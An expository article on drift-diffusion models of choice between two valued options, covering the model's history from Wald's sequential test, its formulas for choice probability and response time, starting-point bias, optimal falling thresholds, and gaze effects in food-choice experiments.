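# Drift-diffusion models of choice between two valued options: response times, starting-point bias and neural value signals

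## What the model describes and where it came from

A drift-diffusion model describes mathematically how a person chooses between two options. In the model, the person gathers noisy evidence over time about which option is better, keeps a running total, and responds once the total reaches a set level. Psychologists first built these models for quick judgements with a right answer, such as whether a word had appeared on a list. Researchers now also apply them to choices that depend on what a person wants.

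Someone who bids $2.00 for a chocolate bar and $1.80 for an orange will sometimes choose the orange, and will usually take longer to decide than if one were a clear favourite. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people bid up to $3 on each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. The participants chose the snack with the higher bid on only 64% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, and they took longer when the two bids were close. Ratings predicted choices better in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010), in which 39 people rated foods from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs, knowing that they would eat one of their choices. They chose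 the higher-rated food 78% of the time, and each extra point of difference between the ratings shortened the response by about 211 milliseconds.

A theory of choice should explain both the inconsistency and the slowness of people's choices, preferably with the same mechanism. The inconsistency alone is easy to explain by adding a random error to each option's value and assuming that people choose the option with the higher total. But this theory doesn't represent time, so it can't predict how long a choice takes.

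### The parts of the model

The chocolate bar is option A and the orange is option B. Their values, uA and uB, are how much the person wants each, and the value difference is uA minus uB.

The decision variable, x, is her running total of net evidence for A over B. It might rise when she thinks of the taste of chocolate, then fall when she remembers that she has eaten no fruit today. One number is enough because any evidence for the chocolate bar counts equally against the orange. The thoughts are only an illustration, since the mathematics requires only a total that moves up and down in small, partly random steps.

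Those steps depend on two quantities. The drift rate, v, is the average change in x per second, and it depends mainly on the value difference. The noise, σ, is the size of the random moment-to-moment changes around that average.

She decides when x reaches a threshold, which is +b for the chocolate bar and −b for the orange. Other authors call the threshold a "boundary", "bound" or "barrier", and many of them put the lower one at zero and the upper one at a, which makes a/2 the neutral point instead of zero.

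Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are at +1 and −1 and that the 20-cent difference between her bids produces a drift rate of 0.4 per second. Without noise, x would reach +1 after 2.5 seconds. If a packet of crackers for which she would pay $1.20 replaces the orange, the value difference is four times as large. If the drift rate grows in proportion, x would reach +1 in about 0.6 seconds. With noise, a run of downward steps sometimes carries x to −1 first, and she takes the orange although she bid less for it. This happens more often with the orange than with the crackers, because a weaker drift does less to counter the noise. A small value difference therefore makes her both slower and less consistent, and the model needs no separate assumption for each. As Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) explain in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, noise makes decisions with the same drift rate end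 at different times and sometimes at different thresholds.

The height of the threshold represents how cautious she is. If she is in a hurry and lowers it to ±0.5, she decides sooner, but a short run of noise is more likely to make her choose the snack she values less. Modellers usually assume that she sets the threshold before the options appear.

The starting point, x0, is the level of x before any evidence about the present options arrives. Zero is neutral. Someone who takes chocolate most afternoons might start at 0.3, with 0.7 to go for the chocolate bar and 1.3 for the orange. This is a starting-point bias, also called a pre-valuation bias, a predisposition or a response bias. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, list studies that use it to represent the effects of instructions, past choices, a liking for a whole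 category of goods, and personality traits.

A starting-point bias gives one option a fixed head start, whereas a drift bias adds a constant to the drift rate in that option's favour throughout the decision. A head start of 0.3 adds 0.3 however long the decision takes, while a drift bias of 0.1 per second adds 0.1 after one second and 0.4 after four. Both biases make the favoured option a more frequent choice, so counting choices cannot separate them. Response times can help, because the two biases affect fast and slow decisions differently.

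Between the appearance of the snacks and her key press, she spends some time seeing what the pictures show and moving her finger, rather than comparing the snacks. Modellers combine these two periods into non-decision time, t0. Response time (RT) is t0 plus decision time, during which evidence accumulates.

Many versions of the model also let the drift rate, the starting point and the non-decision time vary at random from one trial to the next, even when the pair of snacks is the same. This variability is distinct from the noise σ, which acts within a single decision. Early models failed because they lacked across-trial variability.

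### Judging dots and wanting snacks

Most of what researchers know about the model comes from perceptual decisions, in which a person reports something about the outside world. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019) gave the same 30 people a perceptual task and the snack-choice task that Zylberberg and colleagues later reanalysed. In the perceptual task, each person judged whether blue or yellow predominated in a cloud of flickering dots. People took longer when the colours were nearly balanced, just as they did when two snacks were nearly equal in value, and drift-diffusion models fitted choices and response times well in both tasks.

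In the dots task, the experimenter sets the proportion of blue dots and so knows the right answer and the difficulty of every trial. But the experimenter can't set how much a person wants an orange, and has to measure it with a rating or, as Bakkour and colleagues did, with an auction held before the choices. "Accuracy" then means only agreement with that earlier measurement.

Our chooser may take the orange for at least three reasons: noise may have carried x to the wrong threshold, her bids may have misreported what she wanted, or her preference may have changed since she bid. Lee and Pezzulo give an example with the same two foods. A person rates both highly for taste, finds that taste doesn't separate them when they appear side by side, and picks the orange because it is healthier. Her bids could have been honest and still left out healthiness, which decided the choice.

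There is evidence that this problem is substantial. Zylberberg and colleagues predicted each choice from the person's bids and, separately, from values inferred from the same person's other choices. The inferred values predicted better for 26 of the 30 people. Some pairs also came up twice in a session, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together, which is hard to explain if values stay fixed and only the noise changes. Some of the 36% of choices that went against the bids therefore reflect inaccurate bids or changing wants more than a noisy comparison, but a modeller who treats the bids as exact will attribute the full 36% to noise.

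A flickering display supplies new information for as long as a person looks at it, so it makes sense to look longer when the display is ambiguous, but a photograph of a food, such as an orange, does not change. Bakkour and colleagues noted that, for choices about value, it was not known where the evidence comes from or why a close decision should require more of it. They propose that people produce the evidence themselves, by drawing on memory and imagining what each food would be like.

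If that is right, it weakens one justification for adding up evidence. Summing many samples cancels their errors only when the errors are independent. That is a fair assumption for flickering dots, but a very hungry person may judge every aspect of both snacks by how filling they are, and thinking longer while still hungry will not average out the effect of the hunger.

Snack choices can also be slow. Ratcliff and McKoon advise using the model only for single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Lee and Pezzulo, following common practice in preference research, kept individual choices that lasted as long as ten seconds. The model's success with dots is therefore a reason to try it on snacks, but it still needs to be tested there.

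### From wartime testing to food choice

The idea of stopping once there is enough evidence comes from statistics. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, recounts how a problem from the Second World War led the statistician Abraham Wald to sequential analysis. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met the problem while working at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. A Navy captain had complained to Wallis that testing ordnance with a fixed number of rounds was wasteful. An experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was plainly worse or better than the old one.

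Wald published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester calculates how much more probable the data so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if this ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. On a logarithmic scale, each observation adds to or subtracts from a running total, which plays the same role as the decision variable x. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average. This result is much of the reason the model is appealing as a description of a well-designed mind. But it applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, and a person choosing between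 two snacks does not know beforehand how far apart their values are.

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists used the running total to model human response times. In these early "random walk" models, the total moved in discrete steps. The models predicted that wrong answers would take exactly as long as right ones when the starting point was midway between the thresholds. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, data almost always contradict this. Errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard and people are careful, and faster when the task is easy or people are rushing.

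The version of the model that lasted came from the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's work on memory. In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), a person memorises some items and must then say whether a test item was among them. The person compares the test item with all the memorised ones at once. Each comparison works like a counter that goes up by one for every matching feature and down by one for every mismatch, until it reaches an upper limit ("match") or zero ("no match"). The person answers "yes" after one match, but "no" only if every comparison fails. Ratcliff then replaced the counter with its continuous counterpart, a diffusion process. This had the practical advantage that the average rate of accumulation, or drift rate, could vary independently of the noise around it, whereas the two were tied together in the counter. The drift rate was the relatedness of the test item to the item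 in memory.

Ratcliff also let relatedness vary, because people remember some items better than others. This explained slow errors. When the drift is weak, the decision is both slow and more likely to be wrong, so errors come disproportionately from slow trials. Donald Laming had already shown in 1968 that a variable starting point produces fast errors. The standard model includes both kinds of variability. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports few other changes to the model since the 1970s: one diffusion process instead of several racing ones, and a non-decision time that varies across trials.

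*Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) sets out a theory of choice under uncertainty in which preference builds up during deliberation. It was meant to explain, among other things, why people choose an option faster the more likely they are to choose it, and why time pressure can reverse a preference. The theory attributes the noise in this process to shifts in attention among the options' attributes and the events that might occur, as *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) describes. A person comparing health insurance plans leans towards the cheap plan while thinking about cost and towards the better one while thinking about quality. When free to decide when to stop, the person chooses the first option whose preference reaches the threshold. Static theories of choice assign each option a probability but leave out deliberation, so they cannot show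 how that probability changes as a person thinks for longer.

In 2010, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel published their eye-tracking study of snack choices. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, fitted several versions of Ratcliff's model to choices between foods. To their knowledge, this was the first test of the model on value-based choice.

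A good fit to choices and response times is encouraging, but it leaves three questions open. How does one noisy process turn two values into both a choice and a response time? What changes when a person leans towards an option before weighing it, and could an observer distinguish that lean from a real difference in value? Does the brain carry out a similar process, or is the model only a convenient summary of behaviour?

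## How drift, noise and a threshold produce a choice and a time

During a decision, the decision variable x changes according to one equation:

dx = v dt + σ dW

Here dt is a very short stretch of time and dx is the change in x during it. The first term, v dt, is the steady part of that change, where v is the drift rate. The second term is the random part. At every instant, dW is a new random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all the earlier ones. The decision ends when x first reaches +b or −b.

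### One decision in small steps

A computer can simulate a decision by taking dt to be a small but finite step, such as 0.01 seconds. Take the chocolate bar and the orange again, with a drift rate of 0.4 per second, thresholds at ±1 and a neutral start at zero, and let the noise σ be 1. At each step the computer adds 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for the drift. For the noise, it draws a number from a standard normal distribution and multiplies it by σ√dt, which is 0.1. (The square root is there because the variance of the noise, not its standard deviation, grows in proportion to time.)

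If the first three draws are 1.2, −0.7 and 0.4, x goes from 0 up to 0.124, down to 0.058 and up to 0.102. The computer repeats this until x passes +1 or −1. If x passes +1 at the 83rd step, the person takes the chocolate bar after a decision time of 0.83 seconds. With a non-decision time of 0.4 seconds, her response time is 1.23 seconds.

In a single step the noise is typically 25 times as large as the drift. The drift matters only because it always pushes in the same direction. After t seconds the drift has moved x by vt, while the noise has typically moved it by σ√t, and in this example the two are equal only after 6.25 seconds. Most decisions end long before that, so when two snacks are close in value, noise typically moves x more than drift does. Noise also cuts the mean decision time to 0.95 seconds, from 2.5 seconds without noise, because it soon carries x to a threshold, though quite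 often the wrong one.

The simulation's time steps have to be small because x could cross a threshold and come back between two steps, and the crossing would be missed. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, used steps of a ten-thousandth of a second to check their formulas against 10,000 simulated decisions.

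### Two formulas for a neutral start

With a neutral start, nobody needs a simulation to find how often the person chooses A or how long she takes on average:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vb/σ²))

Mean decision time = (b/v) tanh(vb/σ²)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. As v approaches zero, the mean decision time approaches b²/σ².

The first formula can be derived by comparing each path of x that ends at +b with its mirror image. Reversing the sign of every step gives a path that ends at −b after the same time. Each step comes from a normal distribution centred on v dt, so a step of size s is exp(2vs/σ²) times as probable as a step of −s. Multiplying these ratios along the path adds up the steps in the exponent, and the steps sum to b. Every path to A is therefore exp(2vb/σ²) times as probable as its mirror image, whatever its duration or shape.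 This ratio is the odds of choosing A over B, and converting it to a probability gives the formula.

The mean time follows from the choice probability. Since x rises by v per second on average, its average level at the end of a decision is v times the mean decision time. x always ends at +b or −b, so this average level is also b times P(A) − P(B). Setting the two equal gives the second formula. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) states the same relation as a ratio: the average choice, with A counted as +1 and B as −1, divided by the average decision time equals v/b. When the drift is zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so the mean time has to be derived from the variance instead. The variance of x grows by σ² per second and x² always ends at b², so the mean time is b²/σ².

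With σ at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Drift rate v | Threshold b | Choices of A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

Near indifference, drift affects choices much more than response times. Raising the drift from 0 to 0.5 shifts choices by 23 percentage points but shortens response times by only 0.08 seconds.

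### The link to logistic choice

Suppose the drift rate is proportional to the value difference, so that v = k(uA − uB), where k is a constant. The first formula then becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB))), with β = 2kb/σ²

This is the logistic choice rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the value difference goes from very negative to very positive. Wang and Zaman (2016) explain in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* that the same rule follows from the theory that leaves out response time and adds a random error to each option's value, if the errors follow a particular bell-like distribution called an extreme value distribution. Someone who sees only the choices therefore cannot distinguish that theory from a diffusion process with a neutral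 start.

The diffusion model explains what determines β, the steepness of the curve, which the static theory treats simply as a measure of how consistent a person is. β depends on how strongly values drive the evidence, how high the threshold is and how much noise there is. Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, compare the threshold to a magnifying lens for differences in value. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) similarly concludes that β in models of learning from reward is proportional to caution as well as to sensitivity to reward, which is how researchers usually interpret it.

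So a person who picks the chocolate bar 88% of the time may have a clear preference and an ordinary threshold, or half that drift and twice that threshold. The last two rows of the table show these two cases. The choice probabilities are the same in both, so no number of trials could distinguish them by choices alone, but the mean decision time is 0.76 seconds in the first and 3.05 seconds in the second. With σ set at 1, the choice percentage determines the product of v and b, and the mean decision time then determines their ratio, which gives both values.

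Wang and Zaman asked people to choose between pairs of films, mathematicians, musicians and landmarks. Supervised students took about 2 seconds to choose between Gauss and l'Hôpital, with 89% preferring Gauss, but 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, with 41% preferring *The Godfather*. On average, 30% of unsupervised online workers chose the less popular item of a pair, compared with 21% of the students. If the workers only had weaker preferences, the model would predict slower choices, but they averaged 2.11 seconds against the students' 3.18. Faster and less consistent choices fit a lower threshold, and Wang and Zaman likewise concluded that the workers were less engaged. However, the percentages pool many people, so some of the gap could come from more varied tastes among the workers.

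Dutilh and Rieskamp (2015), in *Comparing perceptual and preferential decision making*, used the model to separate processing efficiency from caution in two tasks with the same pictures. Each picture showed 100 black and white dots. In one task, people judged which colour was more common. In the other, the dots stood for marbles in an urn, and people chose between a bet on that urn and a bet on one with 50 marbles of each colour. In the fitted model, the tasks differed because people processed the information more efficiently and were more cautious when judging the colours.

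Such conclusions depend on each parameter representing what its name suggests. Dutilh and Rieskamp list experiments that support this assumption, in which telling people to be less careful lowered the estimated threshold, easier displays raised the drift rate, and an awkward assignment of responses to buttons lengthened the non-decision time. They also cite a 2014 study by Rae and colleagues in which pressure to be fast seemed to reduce the drift rate as well as the threshold. A lower drift rate in a hurried person is therefore weak evidence that she cares less about the options.

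### Why only ratios count

The decision variable has no natural unit. If v, b and σ all double, every path of x becomes twice as tall but reaches its threshold at the same moment. Both formulas give the same results, since vb/σ² and b/v don't change. Modellers can therefore estimate v/σ and b/σ from choices and times, but not v, b and σ separately, so they have to fix one of the three by convention.

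Researchers usually fix the noise. *CogFormer* (2026) sets it at 1, as this section does. According to Srivastava and colleagues, much of the literature uses 0.1, and fitted thresholds then typically lie between 0.05 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.1 in those papers is equivalent to 1 here.

The convention can also hide a real difference between people. If two groups both have a drift rate of 1 and a threshold of 2, but the noise is 2 in the first group and 1 in the second, a modeller who fixes the noise at 1 for everybody will still get perfect predictions. But the modeller will report that the first group has half the drift rate and half the threshold of the second, when the groups differ only in noise.

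### Why some decisions take so long

Response times cluster at the fast end, with a long right tail of slow responses. The model produces this tail without any lapses of attention. For two equally valued snacks, with the threshold b and noise σ both set to 1, the mean decision time is 1 second but the median is 0.76 seconds. The fastest 5% of decisions take less than 0.20 seconds, about half a second below the median, while the slowest 5% take more than 2.6 seconds, almost two seconds above it.

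The tail arises because the next movement of x depends only on its current position, not on how long it has been moving. After the first second or so, the chance that an unfinished decision ends within the next second is therefore roughly constant, at about 71% in this example. Of all decisions, 37% are unfinished after one second, 11% after two and 3% after three. Srivastava and colleagues calculate a skewness of 1.96 for zero drift, whereas a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of 0.

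A constant non-decision time moves the whole distribution of response times to the right without changing its shape, so it raises the mean but not the standard deviation. For equally valued options and a neutral start, the standard deviation of decision times is about 82% of their mean, whatever the threshold. Adding non-decision time lowers that percentage. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose subtracting larger and larger amounts from the response times on near-even choices until the percentage reaches 82%. The amount subtracted is an estimate of non-decision time, which they offer as a check on a fitted model.

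### Equal times for both choices

The mirror-image argument also implies that the two choices have identical distributions of decision times. Every path to the chocolate bar has a mirror image that reaches the orange in the same time, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same for fast and slow paths. With a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the person chooses the orange on 27% of trials, and her average decision time is 0.92 seconds for either snack.

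This happens even though x must move against the drift to reach the lower threshold. The paths that reach it are mostly those on which noise pushed x down quickly. When x takes longer, the drift has more time to pull it back up.

The equality holds only if the start is neutral, the thresholds are constant and the drift rate is the same on every trial. Food choices violate it, just as perceptual judgements do. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) re-examined food-choice data from Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. They grouped the pairs of foods by the participants' ratings and found that, within each group, people took longer to make the less frequent choice.

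### When trials differ from one another

The usual remedy is to let the model's parameters vary across trials. In the standard version that Dutilh and Rieskamp describe, drift rates come from a normal distribution, and starting points and non-decision times each come from a uniform distribution. Variability in non-decision time mainly affects the fastest responses. Variability in drift rate explains slow errors, and variability in starting point explains fast ones. In a snack choice, an "error" means choosing the snack with the lower bid.

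Suppose the drift rate varies between trials, perhaps because the person's appetite for chocolate varies. It is 1 on half the trials and 0 on the other half, so it averages 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the trials with drift take 0.76 seconds on average and 12% of them end in an error. The trials without drift take 1.00 second and 50% end in an error. Within each kind of trial, errors and correct choices take equally long on average. But about four fifths of the errors come from the trials without drift, so errors average 0.95 seconds over all trials and correct choices 0.85.

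Raising the threshold to 2, which represents a more careful person, widens the gap between error and correct response times. Strong drift then almost never leads to an error, so nearly all the errors come from trials without drift. Errors take 3.9 seconds on average and correct choices take 2.6. This agrees with the observation that slow errors are typical of hard tasks and careful people.

A variable starting point has the opposite effect, making errors faster than correct choices. Suppose the drift rate is 1 and the threshold is 1 on every trial, but x starts at +0.5 on half the trials and at −0.5 on the other half, so that the start is neutral on average. x reaches the wrong threshold on 36% of the trials that start at −0.5, which is close to that threshold, and on only 3% of those that start at +0.5. More than nine tenths of the errors therefore come from trials that start at −0.5, and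 errors take 0.46 seconds on average, against 0.65 for correct choices. As *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains, correct choices are still fairly likely from any starting point, so many more of them come from trials on which x started far from the threshold it reached.

In *Vision for the blind*, even a model with both kinds of variability had difficulty fitting the fastest errors in an experiment that combined a bias towards one response with instructions to be fast or accurate.

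A more basic objection is that random variability in drift describes differences between trials without explaining them. A person's appetite changes for reasons, and a bid that misstates how much she wants a snack will make the predicted drift wrong on every trial with that snack. In *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, a study of recognition memory, Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) ask whether systematic differences in drift could replace the random ones. The question matters at least as much for choices about value, because the random variability in drift absorbs all the errors in the measured values.

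### In what sense the model is optimal

The diffusion model is the continuous counterpart of Wald's test and shares its optimality. As Bogacz, Brown and colleagues explain in *The physics of optimal decision making*, the procedure is the most accurate for a given speed and, equivalently, the fastest for a given accuracy. The threshold can still be a poor one. A person who waits until she is 99.9% sure which of two snacks she prefers may be using the procedure perfectly but spending too long on the choice.

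As with Wald's test, the result holds only if the difficulty is known and the same on every trial. Suppose the person knows that the drift rate is either +1 or −1, with equal chances, and that σ is 1. By the same arithmetic as before, the odds that A is better are exp(2x). When x is 1, she can be 88% sure of A, whether x took half a second or five seconds to reach that value. The elapsed time adds no information about which option is better, so she has no reason to change the threshold during the trial.

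Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, use the example of a financial adviser who watches an asset go up or down and must say whether it is rising or falling overall. The adviser wants to earn as much commission as possible per unit of time. If rising assets go up on 70% of observations and falling ones on 30%, and the delay between assets is 150 times as long as one observation, the best rule is to stop when the numbers of ups and downs differ by five, no matter how many observations that takes.

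A person choosing between snacks doesn't know how far apart their values are, so a fixed threshold isn't best for her. If x is still near zero after several seconds, she probably wants the two about equally. More thought would then be slow to settle the choice, and picking the wrong snack would make little difference to her. Her threshold should therefore fall over time, so that she accepts less evidence than she would have required at the start.

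Fudenberg and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. In their model, the person begins with a belief about each option's value, in the form of a normal distribution, and pays a constant cost c for every second she deliberates. She stops when further evidence is no longer worth its cost. The best threshold has no exact formula that they know of, but they found that this one comes close:

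b(t) ≈ 1 / (2c(t + m))

Here m is the time after which the evidence counts for as much as her initial belief. The threshold falls to half its initial height by time m and a tenth by time 9m, and continues towards zero. If she loses a lot by waiting, c is large and the threshold is low throughout. If she knows little about the options beforehand, m is small and the threshold starts high. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore expect people to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even when the difference in value is the same, because the values of apartments are more uncertain.

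Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) similarly derived falling thresholds in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*. In their example, a person choosing between lunch dishes continually compares the value of ordering now with the value of thinking a little longer and perhaps missing the waiter. Adding the same amount to the value of both dishes raises the value of ordering and the value of waiting equally, so only the difference between the dishes affects when to stop. This is a reason to keep one running total instead of two. The argument fails if extra reward brings diminishing satisfaction, and a standard diffusion model can also stop being optimal if the evidence about the two dishes is correlated differently from their values.

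Uncertainty about difficulty favours a falling threshold only in some cases. Malhotra and colleagues calculated that the best threshold falls to zero when some of the assets are pure noise, because an adviser who has waited a long time is probably watching one of those. When the assets are a mixture of easy and moderately difficult ones, the best threshold stays constant or rises. Snack choices are closer to the first case, because some pairs are nearly equal in value.

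A falling threshold also makes errors slow, even if the drift rate doesn't vary. The mirror-image argument still applies at each moment, with b replaced by the threshold's current height. At a drift rate of 1, decisions that end while the threshold is at 1 are 88% correct, and those that end after it has dropped to 0.5 are 73% correct. Slow errors alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a person's threshold falls or their drift rate varies. Distinguishing the two takes more detailed tests, some of which have used food choices.

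Optimality alone doesn't determine the threshold's shape. Fudenberg and colleagues also proved that a threshold of any shape, including a constant one, is optimal for some pattern of costs over time. To predict how a person's threshold should move, a researcher has to know what that person loses by waiting, and most experiments leave this unclear. Many, including the food-choice study by Milosavljevic and colleagues, set a fixed number of choices and no time limit. As Tajima and colleagues point out, participants in such studies gain nothing by being quick, so long deliberation over two equally attractive snacks may be reasonable.

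## From two values to a drift rate

The simplest rule makes the drift rate proportional to the value difference:

v = k(uA − uB)

The constant k sets how much faster evidence builds up for each extra cent or rating point of difference between the options. Under this rule, a choice between snacks rated 9 and 8 should be exactly like a choice between snacks rated 2 and 1. It should also make no difference which snack the person looks at, how sure she is of her ratings, or what she chose a minute ago. Experiments have contradicted all of these predictions, although the rule works well as a first approximation.

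### The first test of the linear rule

Milosavljevic and colleagues had eight Caltech students rate 50 snacks from −2 to 2 and then choose between pairs of them by moving their eyes left or right. The students made about 750 choices in each of two sessions. They were told to answer only when they were sure which snack they preferred in one session, and as quickly as possible in the other.

When they could take their time, the students chose the higher-rated snack on 83% of trials and took 574 milliseconds on average. Under time pressure, these figures fell to 76% and 426 milliseconds. Larger rating differences made choices more consistent and faster in both sessions. Without time pressure, response times fell from 616 milliseconds for a one-point difference to 517 for a four-point difference. With time pressure, they fell from 433 to 401.

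The team fitted four versions of the model. The simple version had a neutral starting point, constant thresholds and no across-trial variability. The full version added a starting-point bias and let the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time vary across trials. The other two matched these but had thresholds that fell exponentially towards zero. The team scored each version on closeness of fit, with a penalty for extra parameters, and the full version with constant thresholds scored best in both sessions.

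Falling thresholds improved the simple version but not the full one. This is unsurprising, because a falling threshold and a variable drift rate both produce slow errors, so a model with one gains little from adding the other. The result is weak evidence against falling thresholds in general, because there were only eight participants and a threshold has little time to fall when decisions take less than half a second.

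Time pressure lowered the fitted threshold for all eight students, by about 40% on average. Their drift rates also varied more from trial to trial, although that change was only marginally significant. The slope k hardly changed, so hurrying made the students less careful without weakening the average influence of value on the evidence.

The team tested the linear rule by estimating a separate drift rate for each size of rating difference. The estimates rose in almost a straight line as the difference increased from one point to four, with an r² of 0.99 without time pressure and 0.95 with it. Over this range, doubling the difference in liking seems to roughly double the drift rate, though a gentle curve could go undetected with only four steps on a coarse rating scale.

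The experiment was also unusually favourable to a simple rule. The pictures appeared for only 20 milliseconds, so nobody could look back and forth between the snacks. According to the fitted non-decision times, the comparison took about a fifth of a second without time pressure and less than a tenth of a second with it. In a shop or at a buffet, people look for much longer, and their choices are related to where they look.

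### Where a person looks

Krajbich and colleagues left both pictures on the screen until the person chose, and recorded eye movements throughout. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, the drift rate changes each time the person's gaze moves from one option to the other:

While she looks at A: v = k(uA − θuB)

While she looks at B: v = k(θuA − uB)

The factor θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of the option she is not looking at. If θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model reduces to the linear rule. If θ is 0, the value of the option she is not looking at has no effect on the drift rate.

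The best-fitting θ for the group was 0.3. With the noise rescaled to 1, the fitted slope k was 0.316 per second for each rating point and the thresholds were at ±1.58. If our chooser rates the chocolate bar 5 and the orange 4, the drift rate while she looks at the chocolate is 0.316 × (5 − 0.3 × 4), or 1.20 per second towards the chocolate. When she looks at the orange, the drift rate becomes 0.316 × (0.3 × 5 − 4), or −0.79 per second, so the evidence builds up for the orange even though she likes it less.

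If she divides her time equally, the average drift rate is 0.21 in favour of the chocolate bar. If she spends 60% of the time on the orange, the average is almost zero and her preference for chocolate has no effect on the choice.

Both equations can be written as one, which makes the role of gaze easier to see:

v = k[(1 + θ)/2 × (uA − uB) ± (1 − θ)/2 × (uA + uB)]

The sign is plus while she looks at A and minus while she looks at B. The first term is the linear rule with a smaller slope. The second term is the effect of gaze, which grows with the sum of the two values. For the chocolate bar and the orange, the gaze term is almost five times as large as the value term, because the ratings differ by only 1 but add up to 9.

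Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half of the trials and tested it on the other half. They rejected both θ = 1 and θ = 0. When they fitted each of the 39 participants separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of them. People tended to choose the snack they had looked at for longer in total. They also tended to choose the one they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other. They looked first at the left-hand snack 74% of the time, however much they liked it, and those who did so more often also chose the left-hand snack more often.

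These results don't prove that looking changes the choice, since people may look at what they are about to choose. Krajbich and colleagues tried a model in which gaze had no effect on the evidence, but evidence in favour of a snack kept the person's gaze on it for longer. This model could reproduce the relation between looking time and choice, but only with settings that made simulated gaze switch between snacks far more often than people's gaze really did. Another model, in which looking at a snack lowered its threshold but didn't change the drift rate, could not reproduce the effect of total looking time. Krajbich and colleagues described these comparisons as exploratory and said their data could not establish that gaze causes choice.

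Seeing the other option in peripheral vision weakens the effect of gaze on choice. *Essays on Sequential Sampling in Value-Based Choice* (Eum, 2025) reports an experiment in which 50 adults chose between foods, either with both foods visible throughout or with each food visible only while the person looked at its place on the screen. Hiding the other food roughly doubled the effect of gaze. The discount on the unattended option therefore depends partly on the display, and a value of θ from one experiment may not apply to another, or to a shopping website that shows one product at a time.

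### Options with negative values

The attentional model gives odd results when people dislike both options. Suppose A is worth −5 to someone and B is worth −4. While she looks at A, the bracket in the first equation is −5 − 0.3 × (−4), or −3.8, which pushes her towards B. While she looks at B, it is 0.3 × (−5) + 4, or 2.5, which pushes her towards A. Multiplying a negative value by 0.3 makes it less negative, so the model implies that people favour whichever unpleasant option they are not looking at.

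Krajbich and colleagues could not test this in the original experiment because they left out every food that a participant had rated below zero. Eum and two co-authors tested it using lotteries with no losses in one condition and no gains in the other. Gaze shifted choices toward the attended lottery just as strongly with losses as with gains, which contradicts the standard attentional model.

Their solution turns part of the effect of gaze into a fixed push towards the attended option, whatever its value. It also measures values from a reference point at or below the worst outcome possible in the situation. If the worst outcome is −6 and serves as the reference point, then −5 and −4 count as 1 and 2, and attention to either option favours it again.

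This difficulty shows that the attentional model requires more of a value scale than the linear rule does. Adding 10 to every rating leaves the differences unchanged, so the choice of zero doesn't affect the drift rate under the linear rule. The gaze term depends on the sum of the values, so moving zero changes its size and can even reverse its direction. A researcher who uses the attentional model therefore has to justify the zero on the rating scale as well as the distances between ratings.

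### Choices between two good options

The linear rule also implies that overall value should have no effect. Many economists and psychologists would instead expect choices between good options to be harder. The difference between $11 and $12 feels smaller than the difference between $1 and $2. If values flatten out in this way, the drift rate for a given difference in money should fall as the amounts rise, and people should be slower and less consistent when both options are good.

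Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*. They ran three studies in which both options on each trial came from the same third of the value range (low, middle or high). In the first study, 44 people chose between snacks, and in the second, 50 people chose between abstract images. In the third, which used no ratings, 70 people learned that each of 12 colours was worth between 1 and 12 points, then chose between groups of coloured squares for money. The three value levels in that study differed only in average value.

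For a given value difference, people chose faster between high-value options than between middle-value ones in all three studies. They were also more accurate with snacks and images, and probably with colours, where the difference fell just short of significance. In the fitted model, these effects came from the slope k, which was almost certainly steeper for high-value than for middle-value options in every study. The difference in slope between middle-value and low-value options was less clear, and for snacks the low-value slope was, if anything, slightly steeper.

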